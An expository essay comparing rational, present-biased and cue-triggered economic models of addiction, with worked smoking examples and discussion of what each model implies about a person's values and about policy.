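# Rational, present-biased and cue-triggered models of addiction, and what each implies about a person's values

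## Addictive goods and three explanations of one cigarette

In economics, a good is addictive when past use of it makes a person want more of it now. Cigarettes, alcohol and heroin are the standard cases, but *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) also applies the definition to work, music, jogging and religion. Becker and Murphy call an addiction harmful if accumulated use lowers a person's later well-being and earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. Cigarettes are the usual test case for harmful addiction.

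Smokers often want to quit but keep smoking. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues used a national survey to estimate that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. Of them, 67.7% wanted to quit. Within the past year, 53.3% had tried, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded.

Economists explain addictive use in three main ways, any of which could account for the same cigarette. In Becker and Murphy's model, smoking is part of a consistent plan made by someone who foresees the consequences and finds the habit worth having anyway. In present-biased models, the smoker also foresees the consequences but gives extra weight to the present, and so plans to stop tomorrow but drops the plan when tomorrow comes. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, treat much of addicts' use as a mistake. Experience sensitizes a person to cues,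 which are the sights, places, smells or moods associated with past use, and a cue can trigger use that the person does not want.

### What past use does to a smoker

Most of the models carry the past into the present with a single number, the addictive stock, *S*. It is a running total of past use that fades over time; Becker and Murphy call it "consumption capital". Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, a study of cigarette taxes and self-control, use this rule:

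Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)(Sₜ + aₜ)

Here aₜ is the amount the person uses in period t, and d is the share of the total that fades each period. The lower d is, the longer past use affects new decisions. For someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day, the stock settles at 20 if half of it fades daily (d = 0.5), and two days without a cigarette reduce it to 5. If only a tenth fades daily (d = 0.1), the stock settles at 180 and is still about 146 after two days of abstinence.

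*Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990), an early application of the Becker–Murphy model to survey data, treats three effects as the marks of addictive consumption. *Reinforcement* means that a larger stock makes present use more desirable. *Tolerance* means that the same amount is less satisfying to someone who has used more in the past. *Withdrawal* is the discomfort of going without, which grows with the stock.

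A small calculation shows how the effects work together. It follows a simple form that O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) give in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* for a person who either uses or refrains, though the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose smoking today is worth 5 units of well-being, less 1 for every unit of stock, while abstaining is worth 0, less 3 for every unit of stock. A newcomer with no stock gets 5 from smoking and 0 from abstaining. Someone with a stock of 4 gets 1 from smoking and −12 from abstaining. This person is worse off than the newcomer either way, but the advantage of smoking over abstaining has grown from 5 units to 13. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this combination the trap of addiction. Harm alone does not create it, since cheesecake, in their example, may damage a person's future health without making the next slice harder to refuse.

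### Weighing now against later

Abstaining hurts now and pays later, so a model of smoking also needs a rule for comparing dates. Economists assign a utility, u, to each period and add the periods up with weights. Under *exponential discounting* the weight shrinks by the same factor, δ (delta), with every period of delay:

Uₜ = uₜ + δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …

A person who discounts this way is *time-consistent*. Tuesday counts for δ times as much as Monday whether the person compares them on Monday or a month before, so a plan made in advance still looks right when the day arrives, unless the person has learned something new.

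*Present bias* adds one more number, β (beta), which lies between 0 and 1 and applies to everything later than now:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

When β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. When β is below 1, the person gives tomorrow βδ times the weight of today, but gives each later day δ times the weight of the day before it. This makes the person impatient about today but fairly patient when comparing later days. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and David Laibson adopted it in the 1990s to describe conflict within a single person.

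Present bias is usually illustrated with money. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On the thirtieth day this person switches and takes the $100. Their model uses a hyperbolic curve, in which the weight on an outcome falls steeply at first and then levels off, but β = 0.7 and δ = 1 give the same reversal. With those values, the $100 and $110 are worth 100 and 77 when the first payment is available today, and 70 and 77 when both are a month away. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, warn against taking such examples too literally, because the theory is about when people feel pleasure and pain, and someone with savings or credit need not spend money on the day it arrives. A craving is a better example because it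 can't be saved for later.

Exponential discounting is a poor substitute for β in explaining day-to-day impatience. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider a person who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. Under exponential discounting, that preference compounds daily, so a day one year from now would count only about 0.026 times as much as today (0.99³⁶⁵). People don't discount next year that heavily, so any noticeable day-to-day impatience is evidence of present bias, even if no one has seen the person reverse a plan.

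### Ten units now, twelve later

Suppose that abstaining today costs a smoker 10 units of discomfort now and brings 12 units of benefit later. Let δ = 1, so that the smoker has no ordinary impatience, and let every day offer the same terms. (In reality the stock would move from day to day and change the terms with it.)

With β = 1, abstaining is worth 12 − 10 = +2, and the smoker quits. With β = 0.7, the later benefit shrinks to 8.4, so abstaining is worth 8.4 − 10 = −1.6, and the smoker lights up. But the smoker still plans to quit tomorrow, because the cost and benefit of abstaining then are both in the future. Both shrink by the same factor, which makes abstaining tomorrow worth 0.7 × (12 − 10) = +1.4. When tomorrow arrives, the cost is immediate and abstaining is again worth −1.6. With these payoffs, the reversal appears whenever β is below 10/12, or about 0.83.

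Two other people would also smoke today. One is time-consistent and puts the later benefit of quitting at 9, perhaps because this person gets great pleasure from cigarettes or cares little about distant illness. The other puts the benefit at 12, has no present bias and values quitting at +2, but has just met a cue and entered what Bernheim and Rangel call a *hot mode*, a state in which the person uses regardless of preference. In the *cold mode*, the same person weighs everything correctly.

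| Person | Later benefit | Value of abstaining today | Value, seen today, of abstaining tomorrow | Act today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, prizes quitting | 12 | +2 | +2 | abstains |
| Consistent, prizes quitting less | 9 | −1 | −1 | smokes |
| Present-biased (β = 0.7) | 12 | −1.6 | +1.4 | smokes |
| Consistent, in hot mode | 12 | +2 | +2 | smokes |

Only the present-biased smoker's own valuation of abstaining changes sign between today and tomorrow. Ordinary discounting, however heavy, cannot produce this reversal. For a consistent person with a δ of 0.8 who sees a benefit of 12, abstaining today is worth 0.8 × 12 − 10 = −0.4, and abstaining tomorrow is worth 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32 when judged today. Both values are negative, so this person smokes and has no plan to stop.

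### Knowing one's own weakness

A person who wants to abstain tomorrow may not expect to. A *naive* person doesn't realize they will be present-biased in the future, so they expect to behave tomorrow as they now want to. A *sophisticated* person fully foresees the bias, and a *partially naive* person foresees it but underestimates it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, formalize these differences with a second number, β̂ (beta-hat), which is the β a person expects to have in the future. The naive person has β̂ = 1, the sophisticated person has β̂ = β, and the partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1.

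In the example, with a true β of 0.7, the naive smoker computes tomorrow's choice as 12 − 10 = +2 and sincerely predicts that today's cigarette will be the last. The sophisticated smoker computes 8.4 − 10 = −1.6 and predicts another cigarette tomorrow. Partially naive smokers overestimate their self-control but can still predict their behavior correctly. A smoker with β̂ = 0.9 expects 10.8 − 10 = +0.8 and wrongly predicts abstaining. A smoker with β̂ = 0.8 expects 9.6 − 10 = −0.4 and correctly predicts smoking, but thinks the choice will be closer than it is.

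O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that some of the behavior naivety predicts is familiar, although economists long avoided the assumption for fear that it would predict absurd behavior. For example, a person who announces hundreds of times that they will stop smoking tomorrow fits neither exponential discounting nor full sophistication.

Sophistication also has drawbacks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), a machine-learning paper, simulates both types as agents that cross a grid toward a large reward and can pass a smaller one on the way. The naive agent walks close to the small reward, gives in and stays there. The sophisticated agent reaches the large one, but only by taking a longer and more dangerous route around the temptation. A sophisticated smoker may likewise give something up for a *commitment device*, an arrangement whose only effect is to make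 later smoking harder or costlier. In the example, the smoker would give up to 1.4 units today for a guarantee of abstaining tomorrow.

### What the cigarette reveals

Suppose an observer sees the cigarette and nothing else. What does the act reveal about the smoker's values?

Economists traditionally answer with *revealed preference*, the principle that choosing one available option over another shows that a person prefers it. By this rule, the smoker values the later benefit of abstaining at less than 10. That is true of the consistent smoker who values it at 9, but not of the other two, who value it at 12.

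Part of the trouble is that β and the later benefit enter today's choice only as a product. A present-biased person with a β of 0.7 who sees a later benefit of 12 will make the same choice as a consistent person who sees one of 8.4. O'Donoghue and Rabin write that to separate β from δ, a researcher needs both choices that trade the present against the future and choices that trade one future date against a later one. They also caution against seeing present bias everywhere, because they think differences in how much people smoke come far more from differences in taste, prices and the peer pressure people met when young.

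Asking smokers whether they want to quit does little to show which explanation fits them. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that such people will make the change once they find a way to raise its long-term benefits far enough above its short-term costs. The smoker who sees a benefit of 9 could say "I want to quit" in that sense, and would quit if nicotine gum cut the discomfort from 10 to 8. A present-biased smoker who says the same thing is expressing the +1.4 value of quitting tomorrow, while a smoker prone to hot modes is expressing a settled judgment that cues sometimes override. The two-thirds of American smokers who want to quit could be any mixture of these three types.

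Public policy depends on the mixture. An *externality* is harm to others from use, such as illness from second-hand smoke, and nearly every economist accepts it as a reason for a tax. An *internality* is harm to users that they failed to weigh properly when choosing. (O'Donoghue and Rabin use the word more broadly, for any harm that past use does to present well-being, including harm the person foresaw and accepted.) The consistent smoker who sees a benefit of 9 weighs all of it and suffers no internality. The present-biased smoker gives up a benefit of 12 but counts only 8.4 of it, leaving 3.6 units out of the decision.

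Calling those 3.6 units an error means judging the smoker's choice by their *long-run preferences*, the ones they would have if β were 1. Gruber and Köszegi defend this standard by noting that a present-biased person voting today on a tax that starts tomorrow would vote according to those preferences. This is a good argument, but it favors the smoker who is planning ahead over the same smoker later, who has to endure the craving.

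An economist or computer program that infers values from behavior needs an *observation model*, an assumed rule for how a person's values produce the observed behavior. Evans and colleagues point out that programs that infer values usually assume people make good decisions, apart from random noise. Noise averages out over many observations, but a consistent bias does not, and more data can make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Their example is a person who smokes daily, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behavior well and still fail to identify what the person values.

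In the example, an observer who assumes consistent choice concludes from one cigarette that the smoker values the later benefit at less than 10. An observer who assumes β = 0.7 can conclude only that the value is below 10/0.7, or about 14.3, so the smoker might still gain a good deal by quitting. An observer who assumes the smoker was in a hot mode can't infer any limit on the value from the cigarette.

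## The Becker–Murphy model of addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy argue that addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational, in the sense that the addict follows a consistent plan based on stable preferences. This definition sets no limit on impatience, so a person who gave the future no weight would formally satisfy it. Becker and Murphy ask, however, whether such a person should be called rational.

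### The full price of a cigarette

In the model, a person's well-being at each moment depends on their use of the addictive good, their consumption of everything else, and the addictive stock *S*. The person plans a lifetime of smoking and other spending within a lifetime budget, knowing what each cigarette will add to the stock. The harm from a larger stock can include lost earnings, as it would for an airline pilot who drinks heavily.

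A cigarette therefore costs the smoker more than the shop charges. Becker and Murphy define its *full price* as the money price plus the value of all its later effects. A rational smoker keeps smoking until the immediate benefit of one more cigarette just equals its full price. With the rule for the stock that Gruber and Köszegi use, this first-order condition is:

vₐ = μpₜ + δ(1 − d)hₜ₊₁ + δ²(1 − d)²hₜ₊₂ + …

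On the left, vₐ is the immediate benefit of one more cigarette. On the right, pₜ is its money price, μ is the well-being that a dollar would buy elsewhere, and hₜ₊₁ is the harm that one more unit of stock will do next period. Later harms count for less because the smoker discounts them by δ and because part of what today's cigarette added to the stock has faded by then.

Suppose a cigarette costs 50 cents, and each unit of stock does 50 cents' worth of harm per period. With δ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, the later harm adds 31 cents, so the full price is 81 cents. If only a tenth of the stock fades each period, the later harm adds $2.95 and the full price is $3.45. For jogging, the later effects are benefits, so they lower the full price. Impatience makes heroin more attractive and jogging less attractive, and Becker and Murphy infer that drug addicts tend to be present-oriented and joggers future-oriented.

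The formula leaves out the later cigarettes that today's cigarette will lead to. On the best plan, the last cigarette of each later day is worth exactly its full price, so smoking slightly more on those days leaves the person neither better nor worse off. Leaving these cigarettes out is valid only because the smoker expects to choose by the same standard later as now.

### When smoking leads to more smoking

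Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if using more of it now raises that person's later use, a property known as *adjacent complementarity*. Reinforcement is necessary for this but not sufficient, because a larger stock of past use can also raise the good's full price. If each unit of stock does more harm than the one before, another cigarette harms a heavy smoker more than a light smoker.

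A quadratic utility function makes it possible to compare the two effects. In simplified notation, the one that Gruber and Köszegi use is:

v(a, S) = Aa − ½Ba² + RaS − HS − ½KS²

A is the appeal of smoking, and B is how quickly that appeal wears off with each further cigarette. H is the basic harm from a unit of stock. R measures reinforcement, the amount by which each unit of stock raises the benefit of one more cigarette. K measures the curvature of harm, the amount by which each unit of stock raises the harm from the next unit.

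Now give a smoker one extra unit of stock. The benefit of a cigarette today rises by R. But after k periods, a share (1 − d)ᵏ of the extra unit will remain, making each unit of stock at that date more harmful by K(1 − d)ᵏ. Today's cigarette will have shrunk to (1 − d)ᵏ of a unit by then too, and the smoker discounts the harm by δᵏ. Adding up all the later periods, the full price of today's cigarette rises by

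K[δ(1 − d)² + δ²(1 − d)⁴ + …] = K × δ(1 − d)² / (1 − δ(1 − d)²)

The smoker responds to the extra stock by smoking more if the benefit rises by more than the full price, so the condition for adjacent complementarity is:

R > K × δ(1 − d)² / (1 − δ(1 − d)²)

(The sum holds later smoking fixed. That is correct at the borderline, where extra stock leaves smoking unchanged, and Gruber and Köszegi prove that the condition holds generally in their model.)

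With δ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, δ(1 − d)² is 0.152. Dividing that by 1 − 0.152 gives a factor of 0.179, so reinforcement has to exceed about 18 percent of the curvature of harm. If d is 0.1 instead, the factor rises to 3.34, because a farsighted person is wary of adding to a stock that will last. If δ is 0.5 and d is 0.6, the factor is only 0.087. For someone who ignores the future, it is zero, so any reinforcement is enough. This is how Becker and Murphy conclude that impatient people are more prone to harmful addictions.

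The figure of 0.179 reflects Gruber and Köszegi's assumption that today's cigarettes fade before they enter tomorrow's stock. If the cigarettes entered at full strength, the factor would be 0.448, but R and K would also change because the stock would be in different units, and the smoker would behave the same way. In Becker and Murphy's continuous-time model, the condition is (σ + 2d)R > K, where σ is the rate of impatience.

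### Thresholds

A *steady state* is a level of use that exactly replaces what fades from the stock. It is stable if a person who strays from it drifts back, and unstable if a small departure grows. Strong adjacent complementarity produces unstable steady states, and much of what the model explains depends on them.

In an invented example of the kind of rule the model can produce, the best plan for a person with stock S is to smoke 2S − 5 cigarettes that day, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 20. The day's cigarettes are added to the stock, and then half of the total fades. A stock of 5 is then an unstable steady state. A person with a stock of 6 smokes 7 cigarettes on the first day, 8 on the second and 9.5 on the third, and reaches 20 on the sixth. A person with a stock of 4 smokes 3, then 2, then half a cigarette, and then none. They have the same tastes and follow the same rule, but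 one ends up smoking a pack a day and the other abstains. Becker and Murphy suggest that this instability is why few people smoke cigarettes or use cocaine lightly for long.

A stressful event can push someone over the threshold. Suppose stress changes the rule to 2S − 2 for two days. The person with a stock of 4 now smokes 6 cigarettes and then 8, which raises the stock to 6.5. When the stress ends, the person smokes 8 cigarettes under the old rule and then climbs to 20. Becker and Murphy apply this reasoning to American soldiers who used drugs in Vietnam. Most gave them up after returning home, but many did not, and others moved on to alcohol. The model is consistent with all of these outcomes, but nobody could have used it to predict who would quit without a way to measure each soldier's stock.

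Thresholds also help explain why permanent price changes have more effect than temporary ones. Suppose a price rise changes the rule from 2S − 5 to 2S − 8, which moves the threshold from 5 to 8. A person with a stock of 7 who faces the higher price for good will smoke less each day and stop on the fifth. If the price returns to normal after one day, the stock will have fallen only to 6.5, which is above the old threshold, so smoking will climb again. A price rise known to be temporary would have even less effect on that first day, because someone who expects to smoke heavily next week has more reason to smoke now than someone who expects high prices to keep consumption down. Whether expected future prices affect present use later became the standard test of the model.

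In Becker and Murphy's model, strong addictions must end abruptly, or "cold turkey", because of the same complementarity. When the pull of past use is strong enough, a moderate amount of smoking is never best. Heavy smoking today is worthwhile if the person will smoke heavily in the future, but today's cigarettes lose much of their value if the person is about to quit. The best plan therefore jumps from a high level to zero at a critical stock of past consumption, and a small rise in price or a minor event can trigger the jump. A rational smoker accepts the pain of stopping at once in exchange for a larger long-term gain, so quitting abruptly need not be a sign of a weak will that cannot manage moderation.

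The model needs a second stock to produce binges. In Becker and Murphy's example, "eating capital" builds and fades quickly and makes a person want to eat more, while weight changes slowly and makes them want to eat less. Eating rises with eating capital until the person has gained enough weight to curb it. Then eating falls, eating capital fades, and appetite stays low until they have lost enough weight for the cycle to restart. In this account, the person plans the whole cycle and never struggles against temptation.

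### Regret

Becker and Murphy offer some evidence that smokers look ahead. They cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34 percent 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, even though smoking-related diseases were decades away for them. These figures are hard to explain if smokers ignore the future. But they do not show that smokers give future harms full weight, since a person who counts only 70 percent of a future harm will also respond to news of it.

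Critics of an earlier version of the theory objected that it implies that addicts are happy. Becker and Murphy reply that unhappiness often causes addiction. A divorce or a death can lower a person's well-being and make drinking more attractive. Someone who becomes addicted this way is miserable, but would be more miserable without alcohol. This answers the objection, but the claim that the addict would be worse off without alcohol follows from the model, and Becker and Murphy do not test it separately.

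Many smokers think that starting was a mistake, which is harder to explain with the 1988 model. A smoker in the model knows from the start how cigarettes will affect them. Twenty years later, this smoker may wish for a smaller stock of past consumption, much as a borrower wishes for a smaller debt, but has no reason to regret the decision to start.

*Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995) addresses this difficulty by dropping the assumption of full knowledge. In its model, an addictive good harms some people more than others, and nobody knows in advance how susceptible they are. People start with a belief about their own risk and update it as they use the good.

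A small example shows how regret arises. Suppose trying a drug brings 5 units of enjoyment, and addiction does 20 units of harm to a susceptible person. Someone who puts their risk of being susceptible at 10 percent expects a net gain of 3 units (5 − 2) and tries the drug. Someone who puts it at 30 percent expects a net loss of 1 unit (5 − 6) and stays away. If the first person turns out to be susceptible, they lose 15 units overall and regret both the decision and the belief behind it, even though the decision was correct given that belief. Orphanides and Zervos conclude that people are most likely to fall into a harmful addiction if they are prone to it but believe it could not happen to them.

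This is a good explanation of regret at having started. It works less well for a smoker of thirty years who regrets each day's cigarettes and smokes again the next day, because that person has had plenty of time to learn how susceptible they are. Failed attempts to quit raise a similar problem. Becker and Murphy treat them as experiments in which a smoker tries a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, until something makes stopping easy enough. Gruber and Köszegi cite an estimate that the average smoker tries to quit every eight and a half months, and they doubt that anyone learns so slowly.

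Later models offer other explanations for why a consistent planner can look inconsistent. Orphanides and Zervos (1998), in *Myopia and Addictive Behaviour*, assume that past use makes people more impatient, so addicts, unlike non-addicts, come to disregard the future. Bose and Makris (2010), in *Compulsive and Addictive Consumption*, assume that cravings arrive at random and that users do not fully know the process that produces them, which leads to repeated relapse. Their remedy is better information about cravings.

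Aissi, Ciotir and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse*, model relapses as random jumps in the stock, which are more frequent when the stock is large. Between relapses, the stock grows with use and fades as before. When there are limits on how much a person can use, Aissi and colleagues report that the best plan alternates between the lowest and highest permitted amounts, which they interpret as recovery and bingeing.

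That result looks unreliable. The person in the model is supposed to maximize well-being, but the proof chooses the amount of use that minimizes the expression it should maximize. Since the utility function has diminishing returns to use, a maximizer would often choose an intermediate amount. Aissi and colleagues also haven't yet fitted the model to data. Even if they repair the proof, the model would still treat relapse as a shock that happens to the person, so it would not explain why someone decides to smoke again after quitting.

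### Prediction, explanation and welfare

The philosopher Jon Elster has argued since the 1990s that Becker's theories are conceptually incoherent. One reason for suspicion is that an addict's tastes plainly change, while the theory assumes stable preferences. Defenders can reply that a smoker's desire for a cigarette grows with the stock of past smoking, but the function that ranks every combination of smoking and stock stays the same. Even the economist Ole Rogeberg (also spelled Røgeberg), one of the theory's harshest critics, has disputed Elster's charge of incoherence.

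Rogeberg (2004) argues in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* that the theory is absurd as a description of real people, because it requires them to estimate how heroin, television or jogging will affect every future stock, to foresee prices and social norms, and to work out the best lifetime plan from moment to moment. Economists usually reply that people need not perform the calculation as long as they behave *as if* they did. This reply draws on Milton Friedman's view that a theory should be judged by its predictions.

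Rogeberg accepts that a false theory may predict well, but denies that accurate predictions would show why people smoke or whether smoking is good for them. A model of a consistent smoker can perfectly predict whether a present-biased smoker will have a cigarette and still understate the value of quitting. So even if people act as if the model were true, that cannot support Becker and Murphy's claim that addicts would be unhappier without the drug, or the policy conclusion that only harm to other people justifies a tax.

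In a 2009 interview, *Kevin Murphy on rational addiction*, Murphy describes the theory more modestly, as an analysis of how "a perfectly rational individual" would behave on realizing that smoking today raises the desire to smoke later. On this reading, the theory is a benchmark, and finding that real smokers fall short of it would not refute it. But in the 1988 paper, Becker and Murphy make the stronger claim that most addictions are rational, though they concede that some behavior associated with particular addictions may not be.

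*Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* also describes rational addiction theories as "empirically unfalsifiable". Rogeberg lists rising, falling, cyclical and even chaotic use among the patterns economists have derived from them, along with gradual and sudden quitting. For example, Becker and Murphy's own paper adds a second stock to produce binges, and it lets life events add directly to the stock so that people who have never smoked can differ in their susceptibility. But "unfalsifiable" is too strong for the basic model, which implies that people will use less of an addictive good now if they expect its price to rise. Data could contradict that. The criticism is fairer when the only evidence for the theory is that some version of it can reproduce a known pattern.

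Røgeberg also tries to explain why economists accept the stronger claims. In a summary quoted in *An economist offers a theoretical model explaining "story time"* (2011), he suggests that colleagues check a paper's mathematics and statistical fit more strictly than its statements about how addiction works or what would make addicts better off, and that sound mathematics and statistics then make those weaker statements seem more credible. Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, concluded that the work had succeeded as a contribution to rational choice theory, with possible statistical uses, but not as an explanation of real addiction or a guide to addicts' welfare.

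Researchers who built the theory share some of these doubts. In *Rational addiction theory*, Melberg and Røgeberg (2010) surveyed academics who had contributed to the literature. Most considered the theory a success that demonstrated the power of economic reasoning, but they also thought the empirical evidence for it was weak, and they disagreed about what kind of evidence would validate it.

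## Adding present bias to the Becker–Murphy model

Gruber and Köszegi keep Becker and Murphy's utility function and addictive stock, but replace exponential discounting with present bias. (Their smoker also can't save, which simplifies the mathematics and changes little else.)

### A game among successive selves

Naive smokers make a new lifetime plan each day, carry out its first step and abandon the rest. Sophisticated smokers know that they control only how much they smoke today, so they take their later choices into account.

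Gruber and Köszegi therefore treat a sophisticated person as a series of players, or *selves*, one for each period. Each self decides how much to smoke, knowing how later selves will respond to the stock they inherit. The selves are in equilibrium when none of them, at any level of stock, could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep responding to the stock in the same way.

To find an equilibrium, Gruber and Köszegi start from the last period of life, when there is no future to consider, and work backwards. With the quadratic utility function, the best choice is always a straight-line function of the stock:

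aₜ = λSₜ + m

Here λ (lambda) is the number of extra cigarettes smoked for each additional unit of stock, and m covers everything else, including the price. Gruber and Köszegi prove that if β is at least 0.5, λ settles at a constant value far from the end of life. If β is lower, they think the smoker might swing between binges and sharp cuts, but the experiments they cite suggest a β of 0.7 or more over a few weeks.

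### The new first-order condition

Let nₜ be the net immediate benefit of the last cigarette of the day, which is its immediate benefit minus the well-being that its money price would buy elsewhere (vₐ − μpₜ). For a consistent smoker, the condition from the Becker–Murphy model can be written one period at a time:

nₜ = δ(1 − d)[nₜ₊₁ + hₜ₊₁]

For a sophisticated present-biased smoker, it becomes:

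nₜ = δ(1 − d)[nₜ₊₁ + βhₜ₊₁ + (1 − β)λnₜ₊₁]

The term βhₜ₊₁ is the harm that the extra stock does tomorrow, discounted for present bias, and nₜ₊₁ represents everything that happens after tomorrow. Whatever remains of today's cigarette has the same later effects as a cigarette smoked tomorrow, and tomorrow's self will smoke until the net benefit of one more cigarette equals those effects, discounted by β. Since nₜ₊₁ already includes the bias, it isn't multiplied by β again.

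The last term is new. It appears because smoking a cigarette today makes the smoker smoke more tomorrow. A consistent smoker can ignore this effect, because tomorrow's last cigarette will be worth exactly its full price. A sophisticated smoker expects to smoke too much tomorrow, and so counts any further increase as a loss. This gives the smoker a reason to cut down today to smoke less tomorrow. The term disappears when β is 1, or when smoking doesn't depend on the stock (λ = 0).

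In the earlier example, a cigarette cost 50 cents and its later harm added 31 cents, for a full price of 81 cents. If β is 0.7 and the harm per unit of stock is unchanged, naive smokers act on a full price of 71 cents, because they expect to be consistent from tomorrow on and so count 70 percent of the 31 cents. A sophisticated smoker with a λ of 0.5 acts on 74 cents. Gruber and Köszegi likewise find that the two types behave much alike in their model.

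Trying to influence later selves can also produce odd behavior. If a permanent price rise will keep future selves from smoking much, today's self has less reason to hold back and might even smoke more. Gruber and Köszegi consider a large increase in today's smoking implausible and rule it out by assumption. They find a milder version believable, in which a normally restrained person gets drunk just before starting an important job because the job will prevent a lasting habit.

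### A lower threshold for habit

Present bias also makes it easier for past smoking to increase present smoking. The condition for adjacent complementarity becomes:

R > K × βδ(1 − d)² / (1 − δ(1 − d)²)

The only change is the β on the right. A larger stock raises both the benefit of smoking today, which gets full weight, and the harm that comes later, which gets less weight. With δ = 0.95, d = 0.6 and β = 0.7, the factor multiplying K falls from 0.179 to 0.125. If reinforcement is 15 percent of the curvature of harm, a larger stock will lead a consistent person to smoke less and a present-biased person to smoke more. But a consistent person with a δ of about 0.70 would also have a factor of 0.125, so a tendency to form habits is not by itself a sign of present bias.

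Gruber and Köszegi's formulas also imply that λ rises as β falls, so temporary disruptions should have longer-lasting effects on present-biased smokers. Massin, Nguyen-Van and colleagues (2025), in *Hysteresis in Addictive Consumption Depends on Time Preferences*, asked a representative sample of the French population about their smoking, drinking and recreational screen use before, during and after the first Covid-19 lockdown. Changes in all three habits outlasted the lockdown, and changes in smoking persisted more among present-biased people. This fits the prediction, although respondents reported their past use from memory.

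### Using or abstaining

O'Donoghue and Rabin reduce each period's choice to using or abstaining, so their model can't distinguish light smokers from heavy ones. But it is simple enough to cover a person's whole life, with temptation changing with age.

In the simplest version, one day without cigarettes clears the stock, so a person wakes up each day either hooked or clean. One of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples has these daily payoffs:

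| | Smokes today | Abstains today |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.7 | 0 |
| Hooked | −1.3 | −12 |

With δ = 0.9, a hooked person with no present bias would quit at once, since smoking forever lowers their total payoff by 13 units and withdrawal lowers it by 12. Now let β be 0.5, an extreme value that makes the effects easy to see. Tomorrow's payoffs then count 0.45 times as much as today's.

A clean, naive person expects that if they smoke today, they will quit tomorrow. Smoking is therefore worth 1.7 − 0.45 × 12 = −3.7, and they abstain. The same calculation applies every day, so they never start.

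A sophisticated person may expect to smoke from tomorrow on, whatever happens today. Being hooked will then lower tomorrow's utility by only 3 units, from 1.7 to −1.3, because the person will never go through withdrawal. Three units tomorrow count for 1.35 today, which is less than the 1.7 units of pleasure from smoking now, so the person smokes. Every later self reasons the same way, and the expectation comes true. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the term *pessimism effect* for the way abstaining today looks pointless to someone who expects to give in later.

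Their other example changes only the appeal of smoking. Smoking is worth 8 units to a clean person on the first day, which represents youth, and 1 unit from then on. A hooked person now gets −2 for each day of smoking. The naive person plans to smoke once and then quit, which is worth 8 − 0.45 × 12 = +2.6. But on the second day, quitting loses 12 units, while smoking once more and quitting the next day seems to lose only 2 + 0.45 × 12 = 7.4. The naive person puts off quitting, faces the same choice the next day, and never quits.

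The sophisticated person foresees this. Smoking on the first day would lead to a lifetime of smoking and is worth 8 − 0.45 × 20 = −1, so the person abstains. Abstaining is worthwhile because it will last, since a later cigarette would give a clean person 1 unit of pleasure and do at least 1.35 units of discounted harm. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the *incentive effect*.

| Temptation | Person | Expects after smoking today | Value of smoking today | Value of abstaining today | Act |
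|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Naive | to quit tomorrow | −3.7 | 0 | abstains |
| Constant | Sophisticated | to smoke for life | −4.15 | −4.5 | smokes |
| High in youth | Naive | to quit tomorrow | +2.6 | 0 | smokes |
| High in youth | Sophisticated | to smoke for life | −1 | 0 | abstains |

The −4.5 in the second row is the value of abstaining today and smoking from tomorrow on. In each example, the person who smokes ends up 10 units worse off, judged by their long-run preferences, than if they had never started.

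When temptation stays constant, O'Donoghue and Rabin find that sophisticated people are more likely than naive people to start using, but also more likely to quit once addicted. Their earlier paper *Doing It Now or Later* similarly finds that knowing about one's bias reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but makes a person quicker to take immediate rewards. If temptation fades with age and an unaddicted adult would abstain, the sophisticated person is never more prone to use than the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider this case more realistic because a first cigarette probably doesn't have the same appeal at 60 as at 20.

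### Rules that a single slip can break

The pessimism effect depends on how O'Donoghue and Rabin choose among equilibria. They assume a last day of life, then take the limit as that day moves further into the future. On the last day, smoking can't do any future harm, so the person smokes. The day before, the person knows this and smokes too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

López (2006), in *Addiction and Self-Control*, shows that without a known last day, sophisticated people can also follow a rule of abstaining while clean but smoking forever after any slip. With the payoffs in the constant-temptation example, a clean person compares 0 for abstaining with −4.15 for a lifetime of smoking, and abstains. A hooked person gets −7.15 from continuing to smoke and −12 from quitting, so the threat of a lifelong relapse is believable.

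López argues that a person's selves would not settle for the worse equilibrium when a better one is available. This is less convincing for someone who has broken many resolutions and has good reason to expect to break the next one. López also concedes that the rule is fragile, because one slip is enough to start a lifelong habit.

In *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, Dong (2025) finds similar rules in a model where people choose how much to use. A *bright line* is a level of stock that a person can stay at or below indefinitely, but above which use climbs to a much higher level. Gruber and Köszegi's analysis leaves such rules out because it considers only behavior that varies smoothly with the stock. Dong finds that without a bright line, sophisticated people end up using excessively even if they start with a low stock. Adopting one prevents this for people with a low stock, but not for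 those with heavy past use.

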